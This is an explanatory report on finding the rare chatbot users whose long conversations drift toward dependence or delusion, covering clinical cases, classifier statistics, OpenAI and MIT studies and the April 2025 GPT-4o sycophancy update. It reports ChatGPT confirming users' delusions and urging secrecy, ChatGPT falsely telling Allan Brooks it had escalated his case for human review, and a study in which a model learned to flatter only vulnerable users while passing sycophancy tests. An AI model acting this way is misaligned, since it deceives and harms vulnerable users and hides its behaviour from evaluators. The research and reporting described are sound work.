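# Finding the few chatbot users whose long conversations drift toward dependence or delusion

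## What is being looked for, and why rarity makes it hard

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer messages in ordinary language, and people use them for work, advice and company. Most users come to no harm, but over weeks or months of conversation a small number become dependent on a chatbot or form false beliefs with its encouragement. The companies that run these services keep records of the conversations and could in principle use them to find these people, but that requires detecting a slow change in a few people amid the everyday conversations of hundreds of millions. The usual tool is a classifier, a program (often a language model) that checks whether a text shows a defined feature. A positive result for a message, conversation or user is called a flag.

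### A case from Denmark

In *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026), the psychiatrists Klaus Munkholm and Søren Dinesen Østergaard describe a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He had used ChatGPT for mundane tasks. About three months before he entered hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. He was writing his master's thesis at the time and coping with a foot injury and illness in the family. The answer impressed him ("It felt as though it knew me"), and he began writing to ChatGPT much more.

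Over four weeks of this, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, "the Herd", which dated back to the beginning of the universe. He also believed he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT's replies confirmed these ideas, tied them to world events and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He contacted several politicians. After eight weeks of intense use, he was in a severe manic episode. His family stepped in, and he agreed to enter a psychiatric ward.

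A trajectory is the course of one user's messages and the model's replies over time, within a conversation or across many. Drift is a lasting change in a trajectory toward dependence or delusion. By the end of this man's trajectory, some of his messages would probably have worried any reader, and Munkholm and Østergaard call his psychotic state obvious. His early messages would not have raised concern, because asking a chatbot to comment on a diary is unremarkable, as was asking one about tariffs in April 2025. Even a message about the Herd, read alone, could come from someone plotting a novel. To see that something was wrong early enough to matter, a reader would have needed several weeks of his messages in order.

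Nothing in the log indicates that ChatGPT treated his state as a concern. He went on writing to it from the ward, and it went on confirming his beliefs. (A user's copy of a log would not show a silent flag inside OpenAI, so this is evidence about what the man saw and not about what OpenAI could have detected.)

The doctors who saw him in person also had trouble diagnosing him. His symptoms fluctuated, he slept normally and he mostly kept up his daily activities, so they hesitated between a brief psychotic disorder with changeable symptoms and mania with psychotic symptoms. They settled on mania only months after his discharge, when the full log showed his grandiosity more clearly than the interviews had. He also told them later that he had still been psychotic when he left the ward and had known what to say to get out.

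It is harder to say whether ChatGPT caused the illness. Munkholm and Østergaard agree with the patient that he would not have become ill without it, though they concede that nobody can know. They base this on the timing, his clean history and the content of ChatGPT's replies. This evidence is suggestive, but first manic episodes often occur at about his age and under stress, with or without a chatbot.

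Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint that Østergaard co-wrote, that risk builds up gradually and seldom arrives at one tipping point. They criticise safety tests for chatbots for mostly grading the last message of a short script, often five turns long, when harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. They compare this to an alcohol programme that treats only people who are visibly jaundiced.

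A second clinical case has a similar time scale. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot. The messages began three months before her parents took her to an emergency department. She had a fever and total insomnia as well as delusions, so the chatbot's role in her illness is less clear than in the Danish case.

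### Delusion and dependence

The DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition and adds that delusions vary in theme, how firmly the person holds them, how much they shape behaviour and how much distress they cause. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) uses a narrower term, "AI-associated delusions", for persistent false beliefs that a person and a chatbot build up together through sustained interaction. The term excludes people who only trust a chatbot too much or come away from it upset.

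A classifier can find a strange belief in a single message, but it can't tell that the belief is fixed without seeing the user keep it despite contrary evidence. In the Danish log, ChatGPT left the beliefs unchallenged, so the conversations barely tested them. A classifier that looks for delusion in text is therefore mostly looking for delusional content and inferring the rest. Morrin and colleagues make a broader claim, that nobody can reliably judge a mental state from a transcript. An agitated, rigid user and a calm one who is open to correction can write much the same words. Morrin and colleagues also note that the psychiatric patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least.

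In this report, dependence means reliance on a chatbot that harms a person's relationships, obligations or ability to cope without it. The definition includes harm because hours of use are a poor guide. A student with a thesis due may spend all day with ChatGPT and be fine. The American Psychological Association similarly advises people to limit their use of AI so that it does not interfere with sleep, hobbies, school, work or social interaction. Morrin and colleagues list compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot, and point out that all of these can occur while nothing in the text looks unsafe. Most of them also happen away from the screen, so a company can see that someone writes at four in the morning but not whether that person works nights.

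Newspapers tend to call the severe cases "AI psychosis", but few psychiatrists defend the label. Psychosis is a wider loss of contact with reality, which can include hallucinations and disorganised thought. The cases that Hamilton Morrin's team at King's College London reviewed showed clear delusions but none of those other symptoms, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at the same college, told Wired that "psychosis is a misnomer" and that "AI delusional disorder" would be better (quoted in O'Toole, 2025, *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*). Moore and colleagues write "AI delusions", because that names a symptom without presuming a diagnosis. Not every clinical case is limited to delusions, though, as Aquilina's patient also heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Some writers keep the popular term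 but qualify it. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* uses it as a descriptive label and expressly not as the name of a new syndrome.

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, objects instead that people apply the label to any case involving a chatbot. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), he explains a typology that sorts cases by what the chatbot did. As a catalyst, it sets off psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them. As an amplifier, it worsens an existing illness, and as a co-author, it helps develop a story that leads the person toward risky acts. It can also be the object of the delusion, as when a person developing schizophrenia decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers. Torous expected a wave of patients after reading the news but did not get one, and he considers catalyst cases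 very rare.

Hospital records mostly support Torous. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) with psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The chatbot was an amplifier in 64% of these cases, the object in 21%, and rarely a catalyst. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that a similar search in the Central Denmark Region found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their illness.

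A company can almost never tell whether its chatbot caused a user's illness or worsened an existing one, because it has the messages but not the medical history. It may not need to know, since a person whose existing illness is getting worse in conversation with a chatbot is also worth finding.

### Four things to count

How common these cases are depends on the unit of analysis, which can be messages, conversations, users active in a given week, or whole user histories. An invented service with 1,000 users shows how widely the answers can vary. Each user has five conversations a week for eight weeks. All but one of them send ten messages per conversation, and the remaining user sends 100. In the last three weeks, ten of this user's conversations contain delusional content, which appears in 400 messages in total.

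| Unit of analysis | Affected | Total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages | 400 | 403,600 | 0.1% |
| Conversations | 10 | 40,000 | 0.025% |
| Users active in a week | 0 in weeks 1–5, 1 in weeks 6–8 | 1,000 | 0%, then 0.1% |
| Whole user histories | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Every row describes the same person. The share of conversations is a quarter of the share of users. The share of messages matches the share of users only by coincidence, because it depends on how much the affected person writes. It would halve if 200 of the messages had the content instead of 400. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 doesn't give a reliable yearly total, because the same people may be counted in more than one week. The weekly figure can't stand in for the yearly total either, because new people keep arriving.

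Drift is a change over time, so only the last row can contain all of it. Reading whole histories requires linkage, which means joining one user's separate conversations so they can be read together. In the Danish case, a conversation from the first week, read alone, would have shown a student asking about a diary.

### What rarity does to a good classifier

Readers need four quantities to judge a classifier. Prevalence is the share of messages, conversations or users that truly have the feature in a stated period. Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, and it matters most to whoever has to act on a flag.

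Precision follows from the other three:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

The numerator is the share of all users whom the classifier flags correctly. The denominator adds the share whom it flags by mistake. When prevalence is tiny, (1 − prevalence) is almost 1, so mistaken flags far outnumber correct ones unless specificity is extremely high.

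Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 0.1% are drifting toward delusion. That rate is invented but plausible, since OpenAI has reported that 0.07% of users active in a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania (cited by Augustin and colleagues). Suppose also that a classifier has 90% recall and 99% specificity, which would be very good for a judgement this subtle. It would flag 900 of the 1,000 true cases, along with 1% of the other 999,000 users, or 9,990 people. About 8% of the 10,890 flagged users would be true cases.

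| Specificity | True cases flagged | Harmless users flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 99.99% | 900 | about 100 | 90% |

Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% removes nine in ten false flags and increases precision from about 8% to nearly 50%. Improving recall has almost no effect by comparison. At 99% specificity, even a classifier that caught every true case would have a precision of only 9%.

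The Vanderbilt study is a real example of the same problem. For the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, researchers searched medical records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then kept the 73 patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis and whose records did concern AI. Three raters read the notes and judged 28 patients to be cases. Another 17 had used chatbots without any apparent effect, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented sign of having talked to a chatbot. Precision was therefore 38%, even though the filter required psychosis. Recall is unknown, because the search could find only patients whose clinicians had mentioned the chatbot in the record. The Danish student's use of ChatGPT received very little attention during his admission, so a search like this could easily have missed him.

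Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which it counts as a flag. A higher cutoff generally raises precision and lowers recall. Moore and colleagues had a language model rate messages from 0 to 10 on each of 28 features. For most features they accepted scores of seven and up, but for those that concerned harm they required at least nine, to maximise precision. They could accept missing some messages because they were describing the conversations of people already known to have suffered harm, not trying to detect anyone.

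A classifier's specificity is lower per user than per message, because each message is another chance for a false flag. With 99.9% specificity per message, if errors fell at random, a harmless person who sent 400 messages would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag, and one who sent 4,000 would have a 98% chance. Real errors don't fall at random, since the same novelist will set off the same classifier repeatedly. But heavy users still have more chances to be wrongly flagged, and many of the reported cases are among them.

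Rarity also makes the classifier hard to check. Someone who reviews 1,000 harmless histories and finds no false flags can be reasonably sure only that the false-flag rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes some 3,000 histories with no false flags. Recall is even harder to measure, because a random sample of 10,000 users would contain only about ten true cases. A classifier that caught nine of them might have a real recall anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Researchers can find more cases by seeking out people known to have come to harm, but those cases are likely to be extreme, and a classifier that recognises them may still miss someone three weeks into an eight-week decline.

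### Counting users and identifying them

A company might want to know how many of its users are affected, for instance to learn whether a new model has made things worse. It might also want to know which users are affected, so that it can help them. A classifier can be accurate enough to estimate the number of affected users but not to identify them.

For a count, a precision of 8% is no great obstacle. Reviewers can read a random 500 of the 10,890 flagged histories in the example. If they find 41 true cases, the flagged group as a whole contains about 900, give or take 260. A second random sample, from the unflagged users, would be needed to estimate how many the classifier missed, and at these rates it would have to be large. If recall and specificity are already known, there is a shortcut:

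prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

With 1.089% of users flagged, this gives back the true figure of 0.1%, although more than nine flags in ten were wrong.

But the formula tolerates classifier errors only if their rates are known precisely. Suppose the company believes that specificity is 99% when it is really 98.9%. The classifier then flags 1.19% of users, and the formula gives a prevalence of 0.21%, about twice the true figure. If specificity is really 99.1%, the formula gives a negative prevalence. Comparing one month with the next avoids some of this problem if the error rates stay constant, but even a large change in true cases has little effect on total flags. If true cases doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, total flags would rise only 8%, from 10,890 to 11,780. A surge of interest in a new fantasy game could cause a similar rise.

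No such correction is possible when the aim is to identify people. False flags and missed cases can offset each other in a total, but wrongly flagging one user does not help find another. Knowing that 8% of the flags are right does not show which ones are, and any step taken for all 10,890 flagged people, such as showing a warning on the screen or messaging a relative, would reach 9,990 who did not need it. Reviewers could sort them by reading every flagged history in full, as Munkholm did with one. But they would be reading the private conversations of those 9,990 people, and would still miss the 100 true cases that the classifier never flagged.

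## The OpenAI and MIT classifiers, on millions of chats and on one man's delusion

In its first study of how ChatGPT affects users' emotional well-being, OpenAI counted emotional conversations without anyone reading them. The study followed the 2024 release of a new ChatGPT voice that sighed and paused for breath. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that outside testers told the voice "I'll miss you" when their work ended. That autumn, OpenAI's safety researchers built classifiers for emotional conversation and worked with the MIT Media Lab on a survey and a month-long experiment. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) describe all three in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*.

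### What the classifiers ask

The main set has 25 classifiers, each a written question that a language model answers about a piece of conversation. Five are broad questions about whether a whole conversation shows loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, doubts about self-worth, or possible dependence on ChatGPT for emotional support. The other 20 are about narrower behaviour.

| What the narrow classifiers examine | Number | Examples of what they look for |
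| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's messages | 12 | Seeking comfort, preferring the chatbot to people for emotional talk, distress when it is unavailable, fear of addiction |
| ChatGPT's messages | 6 | Pet names, claims to be sentient, clingy demands on the user |
| A user's message together with the reply | 2 | Titles such as "girlfriend" or "husband", deeply personal questions from ChatGPT |

A narrow classifier runs only if at least one of the broad ones linked to it is positive. This is a cascade, in which a light screen runs on every conversation and a check that needs more computing runs only on those the screen flags. It saves a lot of computing, because most conversations with ChatGPT contain little emotion. The platform analysis took roughly 36 million classifications for just over three million conversations, or about 12 each instead of 25. But the cascade lowers recall, because the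 second stage never runs on cases the first one missed. If each stage caught 90% of true cases and their errors were independent, the two together would catch 81%.

The language model can answer yes, no or unsure, and is told to disregard any story the user wants help writing and any description of an image the user wants made. This should keep many fiction writers from being flagged, provided the model can distinguish them from people who believe what they write. The set was built to detect attachment, so it is much more relevant to dependence than to delusion. None of the questions that Phang and colleagues list for it is about whether a user's beliefs are plausible or whether ChatGPT is endorsing them.

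For the platform analysis, OpenAI ran the classifiers automatically and kept only the resulting labels, tied to each user's internal identifier. The researchers could therefore track one person's labels for weeks without reading anything the person had written. This limited linkage protects privacy well, but it also meant that nobody could open a flagged conversation to check whether the flag was right.

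OpenAI did little to check the classifiers' accuracy. It tested each one on a small set of internal examples, and Phang and colleagues give no recall or specificity. They describe the output as descriptive statistics "rather than a high-precision description of individual interactions". They also compared the classifiers' results with survey answers from about 400 people. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend set off the broad classifiers more often than those who did not. So the classifiers pick up real differences between groups of people, but may not be accurate about a particular person.

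### Three million conversations

To find heavy users, the researchers took the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode (ChatGPT's spoken version) on a given day, and repeated this on a rolling basis. Anyone who made the list once stayed in the study. The researchers compared them with a random sample of other voice users. The classifiers covered only transcripts of spoken conversations in English, so people who only typed to ChatGPT could not have entered either group, however much they used it.

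The choice of voice looked sensible at the time because, in a preliminary run on 398,707 conversations, most of the classifiers flagged spoken conversations three to ten times as often as typed ones. When the researchers later assigned people to voice or text at random, they found no clear sign that voice made users more emotional. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

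Heavy users set off every classifier more often than the comparison group, in some cases more than twice as often, but they also differed widely from one another. For the roughly 6,000 heavy users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English, the researchers calculated the share of each person's conversations that set off each classifier. On most classifiers, that share was under 1% for most people. Only the top tenth were flagged regularly, a few of them in more than 50% of their conversations.

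These 6,000 people were among the heaviest voice users in the world, and most of them rarely said anything that the classifiers counted as emotional. A company that flagged people for hours of use alone would mostly flag people like them. Combining hours with emotional content narrows the group to perhaps 600 people per classifier, out of the 400 million who then used ChatGPT each week. These 600 are the top tenth for each classifier, and the group differs somewhat from one classifier to the next. Phang and colleagues warn that harm confined to such a small group might not show up in an average over the whole platform.

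The score is a share of conversations, so a conversation of half a million words counts the same as a request for a recipe. A user could spend most of the week in one alarming conversation, have nineteen short, dull ones, and score 5%.

The researchers also looked for change over time. For each heavy user with at least 14 days of activity, they calculated the share of conversations flagged each day and fitted a straight line to the results. A rising line meant the person's conversations were becoming more emotional. Most lines were flat or falling, but a few rose.

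This is the closest the study comes to measuring drift, but it has serious weaknesses. People entered the study only after a day of extreme use, so the data omit the weeks in which they became heavy users. People picked on an extreme day also tend to look less extreme afterwards, which would push the lines downward. A straight line is also a poor fit for an episode that begins and ends. Three bad weeks in the middle of a three-month record would leave the line almost flat. Phang and colleagues add that they could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else in people's lives was responsible for the lines that did rise.

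### The survey

In mid-November 2024, OpenAI showed users from both groups a pop-up with 11 multiple-choice questions, and 4,076 people answered, including 1,743 heavy users. OpenAI asked them, among other things, whether they considered ChatGPT a friend, whether talking to it was more comfortable than talking to people face to face, and whether they would be upset to lose access to it.

The two groups gave similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and slightly more upset at the thought of its voice or personality changing. Only a minority in either group saw it as a friend. People chose whether to respond, and the pop-up appeared only on the website, although the voice mode was at first available only on phones. It is hard to guess which way this biases the results, because someone deep in a delusion might ignore a questionnaire or might welcome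 the chance to tell OpenAI about it.

### The trial

The experiment could go further, because the participants had agreed to have their conversations analysed and had answered questions about their lives. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports it in detail. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, making nine groups of about 109 people each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

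On average, the participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month and also socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues caution that the season or the holidays might explain both changes.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person had started. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total time, the heaviest users showed statistically significant falls in socialising and rises in dependence and problematic use. Average loneliness fell slightly across all participants, so a company that looked only at that average would have missed these changes among the heaviest users.

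The effect of chatbot type was less clear. Among people who spent the same amount of time, those using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text, but these advantages faded at higher use. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text. These results are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the randomised groups, because the voices led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for that time loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

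Among people who talked to ChatGPT a lot, those assigned impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped technology, became more dependent on it than those who chose their own topics. If this result holds up, people can become dependent on a chatbot through conversations with little emotional content, which an emotion classifier could miss.

In the trial, a single flagged message was usually enough to flag a whole conversation, so the heaviest users, who had the longest conversations, again ran the greatest risk of a false flag. Phang and colleagues tried a correction. For a conversation with *N* messages, *m* of them flagged, and a standard length of *K* messages (where *K* is no larger than *N*), the adjusted score is:

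adjusted score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) ÷ C(*N*, *K*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The result is the probability that *K* messages drawn at random would include at least one flagged message. With 100 messages, one flag and a standard length *K* of ten, the score falls from 1 to 0.1. After this correction the heaviest users scored lower relative to everyone else, but they still had more emotional conversations, so length explains only part of the pattern.

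The trial provides little evidence about delusion. If one person in a thousand were affected, 981 participants would include about one. Participants also used the chatbot lightly, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study, which required daily questionnaires, and anyone who became seriously unwell might well have stopped filling them in.

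### Why heavy use and poor well-being can go together

The researchers assigned voices and topics at random, but each participant decided how long to talk, so the link between long use and poor well-being is a correlation. Talking to ChatGPT for hours might leave people less time for friends. People with few friends might turn to ChatGPT because they have time to fill. Or something else, like losing a job or splitting up with a partner, might cause both the long use and the poor well-being.

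The trial data give some support to the second explanation. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT more, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.09, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). The correlation between longer use and a decline in socialising was stronger, at −0.217, but still accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people.

People who started out isolated tended to socialise a little more by the end, although those two findings suggest they should have become more isolated. Phang and colleagues think this may be regression to the mean. Someone who fills in a questionnaire during an unusually lonely week will probably report a better one a month later, whatever happens in between. A company that flagged users at their worst moment and checked on them a month later would see the same improvement, even if it had done nothing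 to help them.

Fang and colleagues found that longer use predicted worse outcomes even after adjusting for people's starting levels. This makes it less likely that the heavy users simply started out worse off. The adjustment can't rule out that something later, such as a breakup in the second week, led to both longer use and worse outcomes. The starting levels for dependence and problematic use were also measured at the end of the first week, so they already included any effect of the first few days.

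A stronger test would randomly assign some people to much longer use, which would be hard to justify if the researchers suspected it was harmful. Random assignment in this trial did change how long people talked, but the text and expressive voice groups differed by less than two minutes a day, which is too little to show what happens to someone who talks all day.

Even if a company can find people in trouble without knowing the cause, the cause matters for what to do next. Limiting someone's hours with the chatbot would help if the hours were causing the harm, but if the person was already alone, it might take away their only companionship.

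### Allan Brooks

In May 2025, two months after OpenAI published the study, a 47-year-old Canadian named Allan Brooks fell into a delusion while talking to ChatGPT. Brooks ran a small business and had no history of mental illness. Over about three weeks, he came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on what he did with it. The conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). Even spread over a full month, that is ten hours a day, more than twenty times as much as the heaviest user in the trial.

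Wilkins recounts in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that the man went without food and sleep to keep talking, and emailed officials across North America about the dangers he thought he had uncovered. He remained somewhat sceptical throughout. Eventually he consulted another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which helped him see that the discovery was not real.

Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years and left before these events, obtained the full transcript with Brooks's permission. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes Brooks's attempt to report the problem. Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately, and ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he asked whether this was true, it said that his words of distress had triggered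 an automatic flag and that it had raised another manually. A few hours later, it told him the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot could neither request a human review nor see whether any automatic flag existed. A false answer like this can do harm, because a user who believes the company already knows has less reason to contact it. Adler mentions another distressed user, a man who died in April 2025 and had thought ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

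Brooks did not take ChatGPT's word for it and wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. He described severe psychological effects, offered his transcripts and said ChatGPT had urged him to contact the US National Security Agency. After an automated screening message, the team sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it stored. He replied that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the safety or legal team. The support team then explained that chatbots can make mistakes and suggested that he give bad answers a thumbs-down. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, but got no further.

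Adler is sympathetic to the support staff, who receive an enormous number of messages and mostly lack training for users in crisis. Still, Brooks's case was about as easy to detect as a case could be. He had identified himself, described his symptoms and offered his chats for review, so OpenAI didn't have to search for a rare case or work around his privacy. Once someone had read his email, the company could have acted on it without a classifier.

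### Would the classifiers have caught it?

Adler then ran OpenAI's classifiers on the transcript. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. Adler wrote that "the concerning signs were there" for anyone at OpenAI who used the tools it had built. He told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but that their signal was disconnected from the rest of its safety work.

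He is right that the tools existed. OpenAI published the code, *Classifiers for "Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being in ChatGPT"* (2025), in March, before Brooks's delusion began. But Phang and colleagues don't list either of the two features among the questions for the 25 classifiers they ran on the platform. Both features presumably come from a second set of 53, which OpenAI also published but the researchers ran only on the trial conversations. The second set has no broad first stage to screen out ordinary chats, so it would cost far more to run on everyone. The 25 might have done worse with Brooks, since a conversation about mathematics might not trigger any of the five broad questions about emotion.

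The high percentages are shares of messages, so the transcript's length doesn't explain them. A long conversation raises the number of false flags but not their share. It is much less clear that the percentages would have made Brooks stand out, because Adler had only Brooks's chats and no comparison group from which to calculate a false-positive rate. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the New York Times that the model was on overdrive to agree with Brooks. If it was agreeing with everyone else as well, a score of 85% might have been ordinary that month. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users, so if just 1% of harmless users had scored as high, the classifier would have flagged about four million of them.

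The uniqueness score is probably more useful than the agreement score, because ChatGPT will often agree with someone who wants a spreadsheet fixed but has little reason to tell them they are special. Adding hours of use would also help, since few people talk to a chatbot for ten hours a day. A rule that combined agreement, uniqueness and hours of use might well have put Brooks on a list short enough for people to review, but this is a guess, and nobody has published the numbers needed to test it.

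One case doesn't establish recall either. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Adler also knew how the story ended before he ran the classifiers, and the case had reached the newspapers because it was so extreme. A percentage for the whole transcript also doesn't show whether the flags would have come in time. An alarm on the third day might have spared Brooks most of the episode, but by the third week he was about to work it out for himself.

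OpenAI could settle much of this without anyone reading a chat. It could run the same classifiers on the chats of people who used ChatGPT heavily in May 2025, including those who talked about mathematics and physics, and count how many scored as high as Brooks did in each week of his conversation. If almost none did, Adler's claim would look strong.

His argument is already persuasive on the narrower question of ChatGPT's behaviour, which both classifiers describe and which OpenAI didn't need to identify Brooks to correct. If a random sample of conversations had shown the model agreeing with nearly everything its users wrote, the company would have had reason to change the model for everybody. False flags would matter less in such a count than in a search for individual users.

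OpenAI's response did not address the classifiers. A spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved its replies to people in distress with advice from mental health experts. The changes included directing people to professional help, strengthening safeguards on sensitive topics and encouraging breaks during long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's safety researchers had suggested such breaks after the study with MIT. Some people at the company thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company did not act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

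## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: good average ratings and harm to a few

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. The release came a month after the MIT study was published and shortly before Brooks's delusion began. The update had made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI had tested the update before release, and most of the results were good.

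OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared that week and concedes that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the testing in detail.

### What the tests measured

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals (for correctness, safety, helpfulness and so on), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward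 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful. The company then A/B tested these, giving some users a new version and comparing them with users who still had the old one. The standout was a version known internally as HH.

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
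| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus replies on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users preferred it and were likelier to return daily |
| Conversations with expert testers | Whether the model's behaviour seemed right | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

The A/B test measured whether people liked the replies and came back for more. Someone in the first weeks of a delusion may well do both, as the Danish student did, and would then count in the update's favour. (Anthropic later found, in a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, that users gave higher approval to the ones that risked undermining their own judgement.)

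OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had published rules telling its models not to be sycophantic. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include that work. A method for testing sycophancy was already available, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

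The two accounts of the human testing differ somewhat. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If they are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. Either way, managers chose good numbers over a few people's impressions, which OpenAI has since called the wrong decision.

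### The withdrawal

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately about absurd flattery. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, to reduce the flattery quickly, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

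That previous version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that the company had not published technical details of its fixes or disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide on a release. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives the size or length of the A/B test.

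HH was easy to catch once it was public because it flattered nearly everyone. An average sycophancy score from a random sample of replies would have been enough for OpenAI to catch it earlier. The company's mistake was in what it averaged, rather than in using an average when it needed a measure of the worst-affected users.

### A model that flatters only some people

A model can also learn to be sycophantic only toward the people it is most likely to harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Most users rewarded sound advice. The rest rewarded encouragement, and the researchers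 described these users to the model as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Models trained on such feedback often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and sometimes scored better.

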